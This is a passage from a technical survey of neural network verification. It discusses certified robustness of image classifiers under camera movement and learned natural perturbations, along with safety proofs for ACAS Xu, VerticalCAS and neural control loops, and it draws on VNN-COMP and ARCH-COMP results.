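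The third step also needs the inverse of Σ. The textbook formula divides by the determinant, and when the matrix is uncertain the resulting limits are very loose. AbstractSplat starts from the inverse of a fixed matrix in the middle of the range and corrects it with a Taylor series, which needs only additions and multiplications. For a single number close to 1, the series is

1/(1 + e) = 1 − e + e² − e³ + …

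If e is at most 0.2 in size, stopping at e² leaves an error of at most 0.2³/(1 − 0.2) = 0.01. The program adds this error to the upper bound and subtracts it from the lower one, so the bounds remain sound. It normally continues to the eighth power, and splits the camera range if the matrix varies too much for the series to converge. In an example with a 2 × 2 matrix, the total width of the bounds fell from 1.22 with the textbook formula to 0.70, while random sampling found a width of 0.66.

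Long, thin blobs remain a problem because their matrices are nearly singular. In one case, an entry of Σ varied by about 1%, but the bounds on the corresponding entry of the inverse were 37.9 and 51.9. Li, Ji and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs.

### Replacing the depth sort

Sorting causes large errors when the depths are uncertain. A second paper with the short title *Abstract Rendering*, by Ji, Li and colleagues, illustrates this with two white blobs that have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 at a pixel. Their depths are x and x + 1, where x is between −1 and 1. The first blob is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But the depth ranges, −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, overlap. A program that uses only these ranges has to allow either blob in either place in the sorted list, so it gets a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper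 limit of 1.2, which is brighter than white.

AbstractSplat compares each pair of blobs instead of sorting them:

pixel colour = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ · Πⱼ(1 − aⱼ·[dᵢ > dⱼ]).

Here aᵢ, cᵢ and dᵢ are the opacity, colour and depth of blob i, and the bracket equals 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. For any single camera position, the formula gives the same result as sorting. Over a range of positions, the program can subtract one depth from the other before computing limits. In the example, (x + 1) − x is always 1, so the order is certain and both limits are 0.9.

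This does not help if the two blobs can really change places. Each indicator could then be 0 or 1, so simple interval limits would also allow the impossible case where each blob is in front of the other. For the same two opacities, these limits would be 0.5 and 1.3, which are worse than the limits from sorting. The method therefore works best when the camera range is small enough to fix the order of most pairs.

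### Run times and loose pixels

AbstractSplat handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. The table gives some of the results. The average gap is the distance between a pixel's lower and upper colours, which can be at most 1.73 (black to white). The last column gives the same measure for randomly sampled views, and the true gap must lie between these two values.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera range | Parts | Image size | Run time | Average gap | Sampled gap |
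|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 2 m, one direction | 10 | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 m, one direction | 200 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 5.7° of yaw | 10 | 80 × 80 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 5 cm, one direction | 1 | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 2 mm, all directions | 1 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

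The limits on pixel values in the garden scene are almost useless, because on average they span nearly two thirds of the distance from black to white. Splitting the range into more parts tightens the limits, but slowly. For the 10 m range, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the average gap between the upper and lower limits from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the run time from 48 to 82 minutes.

Li, Ji and colleagues report that AbstractSplat is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method, which Habeeb and colleagues published in 2024 for scenes made of triangles. The earlier method cannot handle a turning camera. The claim that AbstractSplat gains this speed "while preserving precision" holds only for the smallest camera moves. In one pine-tree test, increasing the camera range from 0.01 to 0.02 m raised AbstractSplat's average gap from 0.07 to 0.24, while the older method's stayed at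 0.05.

### Certified views of an airplane, a car and a truck

Ji, Li and colleagues fed the pixel limits into networks that analyse the images. They also extended the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network gives the colour and density at each point in space. Their first test used a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The camera circled an object at a fixed distance and height, and the program divided the circle into small arcs. It certified an arc if linear bounds proved that the classifier gave the right label at every camera position on it.

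| Object | Scene model | Arcs | Correct in sampled views | Certified | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car | Splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | Splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Airplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |

These certificates cover far larger movements than the competition's MetaRoom instances. Each of the 62,832 arcs is about 0.006 degrees wide, or 4 mm of camera travel around the airplane, and the certified arcs add up to three quarters of the circle. Side views of the airplane and car were the easiest to certify. For the truck, 40% of the arcs looked correct in sampled views but had no certificate. Some of these arcs may contain errors that sampling missed, but loose bounds are a likely cause. This version, AbstractRender,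 bounds each pixel separately, and the classifier was checked without branch and bound.

The second test used a pose estimator, which estimates where the camera is relative to an object, based on the drone-racing network GateNet. A certificate required the position error to stay within 20%. In the splat scenes, Ji, Li and colleagues certified 23.3% of a 6 m range for the airplane and 22.2% of a 1 m range for the truck. In the NeRF scenes, they certified 37.2% of a 20 m range for the airplane and 70.0% of a 2 m range for the truck. The estimator's errors explain much of why the rest was not certified. For the truck in the NeRF scene, only 75.1% of the range met the error limit in sampled views, so a perfect verifier could have added at most about five percentage points.

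### Whether the reconstruction matches the real scene

All these certificates cover images rendered from a model of the scene. They apply to a real camera only if the model reproduces what the camera would see, including surfaces that come into view as it moves. Most of the scenes in these experiments are simulated or synthetic, so the results provide little evidence of how well this condition holds outdoors.

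Ji, Li and colleagues measured how closely their reconstructions matched reference images. For the splat scenes, their figures convert to a typical error per colour value of about 10 out of 255 for the airplane, 11 for the car, 15 for the truck, and 29 for both the airport and the garden. Shrinking an image to the size a classifier needs would average out some of this error, but it is still too large to cover with an extra margin of pixel noise.

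Engineers could test the model more directly by taking photographs from measured positions within the certified range and checking that every pixel lies between its computed limits. A pixel outside them would show that the model is wrong. Passing would be weak evidence where the limits are loose, because any photograph would pass if the limits ran from black to white. Engineers could also compare the network's answers on real and rendered images from the same positions. With enough randomly chosen positions, this would support a probabilistic guarantee, but only for the conditions in which they took the photographs. Neither the model nor the certificate covers later changes to the scene, such as a truck parking there the next day.

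AbstractSplat can also allow for some uncertainty about the scene. Li, Ji and colleagues computed pixel limits while the positions of two trees varied by 1 m, and again while the trees' colour and opacity varied. If engineers could show that the real scene lies within such ranges, the certificate would cover it. Ji, Li and colleagues leave inaccurate reconstructions to future work. Wider ranges would also loosen the pixel limits, which are often too loose already.

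## Natural changes learned by a generative model

No short formula describes how a photograph of a street changes when snow covers it, and rendering the snow from a model of the scene would require modelling it in fine detail. The same problem arises when a face ages or a different person writes a digit. For such changes, researchers train a neural network to learn the perturbation set from examples.

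### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, an original x and a changed version of it. They train a generator g(x, z) that takes the original and a list of numbers z, called a latent code, and outputs a changed image. One code might produce light fog and another heavy blur. The perturbation set is

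S(x) = all images g(x, z) with z in a small ball.

This is an ordinary ℓ2 norm ball, except that it contains codes instead of images.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder with three parts. During training, an encoder receives both images of a pair and computes a range of codes for the change between them. A second network, the prior, computes a range from the original alone. The decoder rebuilds the changed image from the original and a code in the encoder's range. The training loss penalises errors in the rebuilt image and differences between the two ranges. The second penalty is necessary because a new photograph comes without a changed version, so its range of codes must come from the prior. The prior gives a centre μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the set contains the decoder's output for every code μ(x) + u·σ(x) where u has length at most ε. At u = 0 the decoder produces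 a typical changed image, so the set need not contain the original.

Wong and Kolter set the radius ε to the largest distance from the centre among the encodings of held-out pairs. The radius was 28 for CIFAR-10 images with 12 simulated corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and several kinds of blur.

Wong and Kolter certified classifiers on this set with randomised smoothing, adding the noise to the code. With the largest noise level they tried, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9, which contains the codes of half the corrupted images. At radius 10.2, which contains the codes of three quarters of them, its certified accuracy was zero. Most images with defocus blur or JPEG compression have codes within 3.9, but even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow, so these certificates do not cover those weather corruptions.

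They suspect that the noise carries the codes too far. In about 500 dimensions, noise with their standard deviation of 3.19 moves a code by about 71, well outside the ball of radius 28. (They give a length of 23, which fits a standard deviation of 1.)

A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The network had to name the material at every pixel. It labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes. Wong and Kolter certified 12.4% of pixels at the radius that contains half of those changes.

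### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) replaced the vote with a deterministic proof. The generator's output is the classifier's input, so the two form a single network. With the photograph fixed, the code is the network's only free input, and a verifier can check whether the label stays the same for every code in the ball. If it doesn't, the verifier returns a code that changes the label, and the generator turns that code into an image a person can inspect. The image may show a mistake by the classifier or an unrealistic output from the generator.

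The generator's last layer made verification difficult. It usually applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), to each colour value v to keep it between 0 and 1, so an MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once a verifier fixes the sign of its input, but a sigmoid stays curved however many times the verifier splits its input range. According to Wu and colleagues, existing verifiers approximated each sigmoid once and could not improve the approximation if the proof failed.

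Suppose v lies between 0 and 4, where the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.98 and gradually flattens. The straight line between the endpoints is a valid lower bound, but at v = 2 it allows a value of 0.74, while the sigmoid's true value is 0.88. A verifier can then report a counterexample that depends on this impossible pixel value.

Wu and colleagues' method checks every reported counterexample against the real sigmoids. Where a pixel is wrong, it adds a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the sigmoid curve at that pixel's input. In the example, one piece runs from 0.5 to 0.88 and the other from 0.88 to 0.98, which rules out 0.74. A verifier for ReLU networks can already split a single bend like this into two cases. The method repeats this until it finds a proof or a genuine counterexample. It adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round, because refining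 thousands of pixels at once would create too many cases.

Across ten pairs of generators and classifiers, refinement increased the average certified radius by 5 to 13% compared with the same verifier without refinement. For one pair trained on sheared (slanted) digits, the average radius rose from 0.139 to 0.157 and the average running time from 8 to 84 seconds.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. Each generator scales its codes differently, so the same radius can mean a large change in one row and a small one in another.

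| Dataset | Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The phrase "real-world" in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper overstates what they tested. They produced all the changed images with software, and of the seven kinds of change, only fog lacks a short formula. For the other six, an exact description like those for rotation and lighting would give a better perturbation set than a learned one.

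### Two competition benchmarks

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark from the same line of work, in which a generator shears an MNIST digit and a classifier labels the result. Ladner and colleagues report that six verifiers solved all 72 instances in 2026, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. Kaulen's minimal program solved 61 without splitting. Sigmoids are no longer a special obstacle, since α,β-CROWN can now branch on general non-linear functions.

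Of the combined network's 792 inputs, 784 are the fixed digit and the other eight are the code u. Even a box that allows each number in u to vary by 0.5 either way contains only about one in 2,000 of the codes that the prior would draw. The box covers a larger share of the actual shears if some of the eight numbers barely affect the image, but a proof at the radii in the table may still cover only a small part of what the generator can produce.

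The other benchmark uses a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Its generator draws the view from a car's camera, with another vehicle at a requested distance. Its discriminator, trained alongside the generator to tell real images from generated ones, also estimates the distance. The joined network has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

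The property is that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. A proof shows that the generator and discriminator are consistent over a small range of inputs, but not that either is accurate for a real road. A counterexample does not show which of them is wrong. A later section covers the use of such generators to verify a vehicle's steering.

Sampling can miss violations even when a network has only five inputs. SobolBox, a verifier that samples a network's outputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation, gave two wrong answers on this benchmark. It found 10 of the 12 counterexamples, so it probably reported the other two instances as safe.

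### One direction for each change

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduced GCERT, which certifies one kind of change at a time. GCERT starts from a common generative model and retrains it slightly so that its codes have two properties. Moving a code in different perpendicular directions changes different features of the image, and the image changes continuously along the way. All versions of an image under one change, up to a chosen strength, then correspond to a straight segment of codes:

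z + t·v, with t between 0 and the maximum strength,

where v is the direction for that change. The verifier has a single number to vary, as it does for rotation, however many numbers the code contains. But a segment covers only one change, while a ball also covers mixtures. The segment also starts from a generated image, so a certificate for a real photograph needs a code that reproduces the photograph closely.

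Diffusion models can produce more realistic images of weather than these generators, but they usually run a large network many times for each image. A verifier would have to carry its bounds through every run. The diffusion model in the ImageNet smoothing experiments was about eight times as large as the largest network in the cGAN benchmark. Smoothing over the code avoids this problem because it only runs the generator and does not analyse it.

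### From generated images to real ones

The argument from a certificate to safety under natural changes has two premises:

1. The classifier is right about every image that the generator produces from the ball of codes.
2. Those images include every natural change that matters.
3. Therefore, the classifier is right under every natural change that matters.

A verifier proves the first premise. The second is a claim about the world, and only measurements can support it.

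Wong and Kolter measured coverage by searching the ball for the code that best reproduced each changed image from the test set. The mean squared error per pixel value averaged 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for the lighting changes. Random codes gave 0.029 and 0.049, so the generators had learned something about the changes. The search may have missed better codes, in which case the true errors are smaller.

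Even a small error makes the second premise false as it stands, because the real image is not in the set. One could repair the argument by proving that the classifier is right within some distance of every generated image, and showing that every real changed image lies within that distance of one. But the proof would again have to cover all 3,072 pixel dimensions, and the distance is too large for current methods. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of √(3,072 × 0.005), or about 3.9. The largest of the usual ℓ2 radii for CIFAR-10 is 108/255, or 0.42. If Wong and Kolter rescaled the pixel values to unit spread before training, as is common, the distance would be about 1, still more than twice that radius.

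An average error is also weak evidence for a claim about every change. A stronger test would count how many held-out images lie within the chosen distance. If 300 randomly chosen images all did, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of images from the same source do. The final guarantee would then be probabilistic, even with a rigorous proof of the first premise.

New kinds of change can fall outside the learned set. Wong and Kolter tested their smoothed classifiers on three corruptions that were not in the generator's training data. At the largest noise level, accuracy was 84.7% on the corruptions used in training and 65.0% on the new ones. A classifier with standard training scored 67.0% and 68.1% on the same two groups, so the new corruptions were not harder in themselves.

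A generator trained on simulated fog also needs testing on photographs of real fog, because *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods which help against synthetic changes bring little or no consistent improvement on real ones. Training on paired real photographs would be better, but Wu and colleagues point out that photographing the same street under many conditions can be costly.

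A ball of codes can also be too large. At the full lighting radius, Wong and Kolter's search found images with shadows dark enough to hide the objects. Requiring a classifier to be right about these images denies it certificates it deserves, but does not produce false ones. Wu and colleagues want people to inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples, and to correct the specification as they go.

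### Whether similarity can be formalised

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the use of norm balls (ℓp covers distances such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞). They argue that semantic similarity, or whether two images mean the same thing to a person, cannot be formalised. They also call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness and a minimal requirement for using a model in security-critical settings.

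The first claim is convincing about similarity in general, and Tramèr and colleagues' proof about distances that match the true labels supports it. Learned perturbation sets aim only to describe one family of changes well enough that people can measure the errors. Norm balls also have this problem. They are defined exactly, but whether every image in a ball deserves the same label is as informal a question as whether a generator covers all snow. Tramèr and colleagues found that some images in their MNIST balls deserved a different label.

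Wong and Kolter's experiments offer some support for the second claim. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers on ordinary corrupted images and on the worst images an attack found in the learned set at each of two radii.

| Training | Ordinary corruptions | Worst found, radius 3.9 | Worst found, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On corrupted images | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
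| Against ℓ∞ noise | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Against the generator's worst images | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained against ℓ∞ noise withstood the attacks better than the one trained on the corruptions themselves. But on ordinary corruptions it scored only four points higher than the classifier given standard training, and at the larger radius it was 32 points behind the one trained with the generator. Wu and colleagues found the same order when certifying sheared digits at radius 0.1. They certified 62.4% of correctly classified digits after standard training, 73.8% after training against pixel noise and 86.6% after training that modelled the shear. Training against pixel noise therefore helps with other changes, but much less than training on the change itself.

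Robustness can also carry over to new kinds of images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several domains and tested them on one they had not seen. Both certified robustness and robustness to known attacks carried over to some degree, but the amount did not correlate well with a standard measure of visual similarity between the domains. These results concern attacks on images from the new domain, and a model can resist those and still change its answer when the same scene moves from one domain to the other.

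## Safety rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

When a network has only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning, engineers can write rules that must hold throughout a region of the input space, without starting from any example in a dataset. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. To replace a lookup table that took up too much memory, engineers trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

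Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### One rule in numbers

The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex set out ten rules for these networks. The third, used as the example in the first section, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The table gives its limits in physical units and as the scaled values the networks receive. For example, a distance of 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 19,791)/60,261 = −0.3035.

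| Input | Range | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's relative heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |

To describe a counterexample, the VNN-LIB file asks for five inputs in the scaled ranges for which y₀, the score for "clear of conflict", is no higher than any of the other four scores:

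y₀ ≤ y₁, y₀ ≤ y₂, y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

To prove the rule on one part of the region, a verifier only has to find one advisory that always scores lower than y₀ there. This could be a strong left turn in one part and a strong right turn in another. A robustness certificate requires more, because the correct class has to outscore every other class.

The region covers about one part in 40 million of the input space by volume and leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters. Headings run from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the rule does not cover it.

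### From days to seconds

VNN-COMP checks the first four rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, proving the rule in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

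α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds for a proof and about 0.3 seconds for a counterexample. One of the hardest proofs took it 12.9 seconds. On the same problem nnenum took 67 seconds without a graphics processor, so better hardware explains only part of the progress since 2017. Splitting still matters, since Kaulen's minimal program, which never splits, settled only 92 of the problems.

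The individual results appear to follow the order of the rules. If so, the third rule holds for 42 networks and fails for three. Those three handle aircraft whose last advisory was "clear of conflict" and that have the longest time left before losing vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advice in those cases, and the Reluplex paper exempted these networks from the rule.

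The second rule requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 39 of the 45 networks violate it. A violation could cause a needless turn but would not in itself bring the aircraft together, so the number of counterexamples is a poor measure of danger.

### Rules that compare two runs

Some requirements concern a pair of runs:

- Monotonicity: raising one input while the others stay fixed never lowers (or never raises) a given output.
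- Equivalence: two networks give the same answer, or nearly the same scores, for every input in a region.
- Global robustness: any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same label.

The original VNN-LIB format could not express any of these, because a file described one run of one network. Researchers worked around this by merging several networks into one before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file differs from the networks that run in practice. Merging also prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between two copies of the same network. The format could not compare an output with an input either, so LinearizeNN, a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, needed an added connection that copies the inputs to the output.

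VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a file declare several networks. It can mark one as equal to another, meaning a second run of the same network, or as isomorphic, meaning that the structure is the same but the weights may differ. Suppose a greater distance should never worsen the score for "clear of conflict". The file declares two runs of one network, with inputs x and x′ and outputs y and y′. Since lower scores are better, a counterexample satisfies

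x₀ ≤ x′₀, x₁ = x′₁, …, x₄ = x′₄ and y′₀ > y₀,

where x₀ is the distance. Without the equalities the verifier would have ten free inputs, and with them it has six.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in the new format. Ladner and colleagues are still waiting for descriptions of both, so the exact properties are unclear. In the monotonic benchmark, all 50 properties were false, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all of them. These violations could be serious or trivial, since even a score rise of 0.001 over a few feet breaks monotonicity.

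The isomorphic benchmark probably compares pairs of networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for 4. PyRAT settled 40, Vibecheck settled 38, and the Technical University of Munich's CORA settled 32. The other nine verifiers settled none. Three of these four tools had tied on the original rules, so comparing networks is harder for them.

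### Bounding the difference between two runs

Global robustness always fails at the boundaries between labels. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) therefore require two nearby inputs to get the same label only when the network is confident about both. They measure confidence with softmax, which converts the network's scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. An earlier, stricter version required confidence about only one of the inputs.

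Their method bounds the difference between the two runs directly. They illustrate it with the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), this time with inputs that lie between 0 and 1 and may each differ by up to 0.1 between the runs. Bounding each run separately puts each output between 0 and 3, which would allow a difference of 3. But x₁ + x₂ can differ by at most 0.2 between the runs, and so can x₁ − x₂. A ReLU never magnifies a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

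Their tool, TwoSafe, carries bounds on both runs, and on the difference between them, through the network together. It uses zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of independent shifts. In the example, both inputs are centred at 0.5. They share a shift of up to 0.45 in either direction, and each also has its own shift of up to 0.05 in either direction. Because the shared shift moves both inputs equally, they can differ by at most 0.1.

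TwoSafe splits the shifts because cutting the input range in half would lose every pair with one input on each side of the cut. The resulting parts overlap slightly but still include all the pairs.

Earlier methods for this property had handled networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe proved it for an ACAS Xu network with 300, allowing each scaled input to differ by 0.001, which corresponds to about 60 feet of distance, 0.36 degrees of angle and one foot per second of speed. The proof took 146 seconds at a confidence threshold of 99% and almost two hours at 60%.

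Despite the name "global", the proof covers only distant and much slower intruders, which make up about one part in 5,000 of the input space. Athavale and colleagues also define the label as the class with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score. The result therefore applies to the advisories ACAS Xu issues only if Athavale and colleagues reversed the signs of the scores.

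### When correct advice is not enough

Aircraft may still come too close even if every advisory is correct, because their separation also depends on where they start and how the pilot responds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), part of a yearly comparison of tools for verifying systems with neural network controllers, includes VerticalCAS as an example. This relative of ACAS Xu advises a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory.

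In the test, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder that is flying level 129 to 133 feet below it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. When VerticalCAS advises a climb, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The table shows results from two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, which agreed on every case. The worst response is the permitted acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together.

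| Initial descent | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

At an initial closing speed of 22.5 ft/s, the outcome depends on how strongly the pilot accelerates. If the gap is 129 feet and VerticalCAS advises a climb at once, an acceleration of a quarter of g leaves a gap of 110.5 feet after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.7 after three. With 7/24 of g, the gap is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet at the same times.

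If the vertical gap is 129 feet and closing at 25.5 ft/s, even the strongest permitted climb leaves only 99.5 feet after two seconds. A perfect network would also fail this test, so the violation doesn't show that the advisory was bad.

The test also differs from a real near-collision, which requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well. In the test, the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and it ends after 10 seconds. Any violation therefore occurs at least 15 seconds before they could meet, and a proof does not cover the moment they pass each other.

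### Following the system step by step

VerticalCAS and the aircraft form a closed loop, because each advisory changes the state that the network sees next. If s is the current state, N the network and F the laws of motion, the next state is

F(s, N(s)).

A reachability tool starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step. It then repeats this from the new set. The computed sets may also include states the system cannot reach. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

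The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the state is a single number x, the network outputs N(x) = x, and the next state is x − 0.5·N(x). Each step halves x, so a range from −1 to 1 shrinks to about −0.001 to 0.001 in ten steps. A tool that treats x and N(x) as independent intervals gets −1.5 to 1.5 after the first step and about −58 to 58 after ten. Reachability tools therefore use more elaborate sets that represent how the network's output depends on the state.

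ARCH-COMP 2026 ran four such tools on 12 benchmarks, with controllers of no more than 1,000 neurons. The table shows some of the results.

| System | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved a safe distance, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
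| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| The same, robust training | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a system is to verify. The docking spacecraft has only four, but its speed limit depends non-linearly on its position, which Sasaki and colleagues consider the main obstacle. The spacecraft seemed stable in simulations, but the set of reachable states computed by CORA grew too large to be useful. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps.

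The robot's robust controller was trained on whole sets of states, which let CORA verify it about 180 times as fast as it verified the standard one.

A proof also depends on when the network updates its output. One of the tools, immrax, assumes that the network updates continuously, while in the benchmarks it updates at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the system meets the specification with fixed intervals, but immrax found a violation with continuous updates.

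### Proofs without a time limit

Reachable sets cover only a fixed period. An invariant can prove safety for an unlimited time. The proof needs a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(F(s, N(s))) ≤ 0.

The third condition prevents B from going from zero or below to a positive value in one step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. A verifier checks this condition by searching for a single state that violates it, without following the system over time.

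Consider a car that brakes at 5 m/s² towards a wall. At a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop. With d as the distance to the wall, a suitable function is

B = v²/10 − d.

At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the car has not crashed, but it needs 40 metres to stop and B is 10. The function excludes such states before a crash occurs. While the car brakes, d and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so B stays constant and the third condition holds. An invariant for VerticalCAS would similarly have to exclude the state in which the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 ft/s.

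For most systems, B is harder to write down, so researchers train a network to compute it. Cersyve is a set of tools for doing this. It is also a VNN-COMP benchmark, with control tasks that have two to six state variables. Each instance combines the controller, the laws of motion and B into one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, which the verifier has to check for every state in a bounded region. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Each task comes with a pre-trained and a fine-tuned version of B. The even split suggests that the fine-tuned versions passed and the pre-trained ones failed, although Ladner and colleagues do not report this.

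An invariant keeps a system out of unsafe states but does not guarantee that it reaches its goal. A Lyapunov function V can prove stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(F(s, N(s))) < V(s).

V = x² works for the earlier system that halves x at each step, because V falls to a quarter of its value each time.

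The α,β-CROWN team proposed a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. Each of its 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other verifier proved any. Random rings can leave gaps, so the 68 proofs together do not prove that the quadrotor is stable. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a guarantee for the original equations would need a bound on that network's error.

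### Why state variables are expensive

The reachability tools handled 12 state variables, while Cersyve and the Lyapunov benchmark go up to only six. One likely reason is that reachability analysis can start from a small set of states and compute only the states that follow from them. The quadrotor in ARCH-COMP started with six of its 12 variables at exactly zero, but CROWN-Reach still divided the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach, another of the four tools, proved the property only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

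The conditions on an invariant or a Lyapunov function must hold throughout a region that extends in every state dimension. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives a million parts for six variables and a trillion for twelve. A verifier with good bounds can check larger parts and may need far fewer of them, but the number still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Someone also has to find a suitable B or V before the verifier can check it, and a counterexample anywhere in the region means more training.

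In these benchmarks, the controller receives quantities such as position and speed directly. A camera-based controller instead receives thousands of pixel values, and a proof about the control loop must also include a description of how each state produces an image.

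## Vehicles steered by camera images

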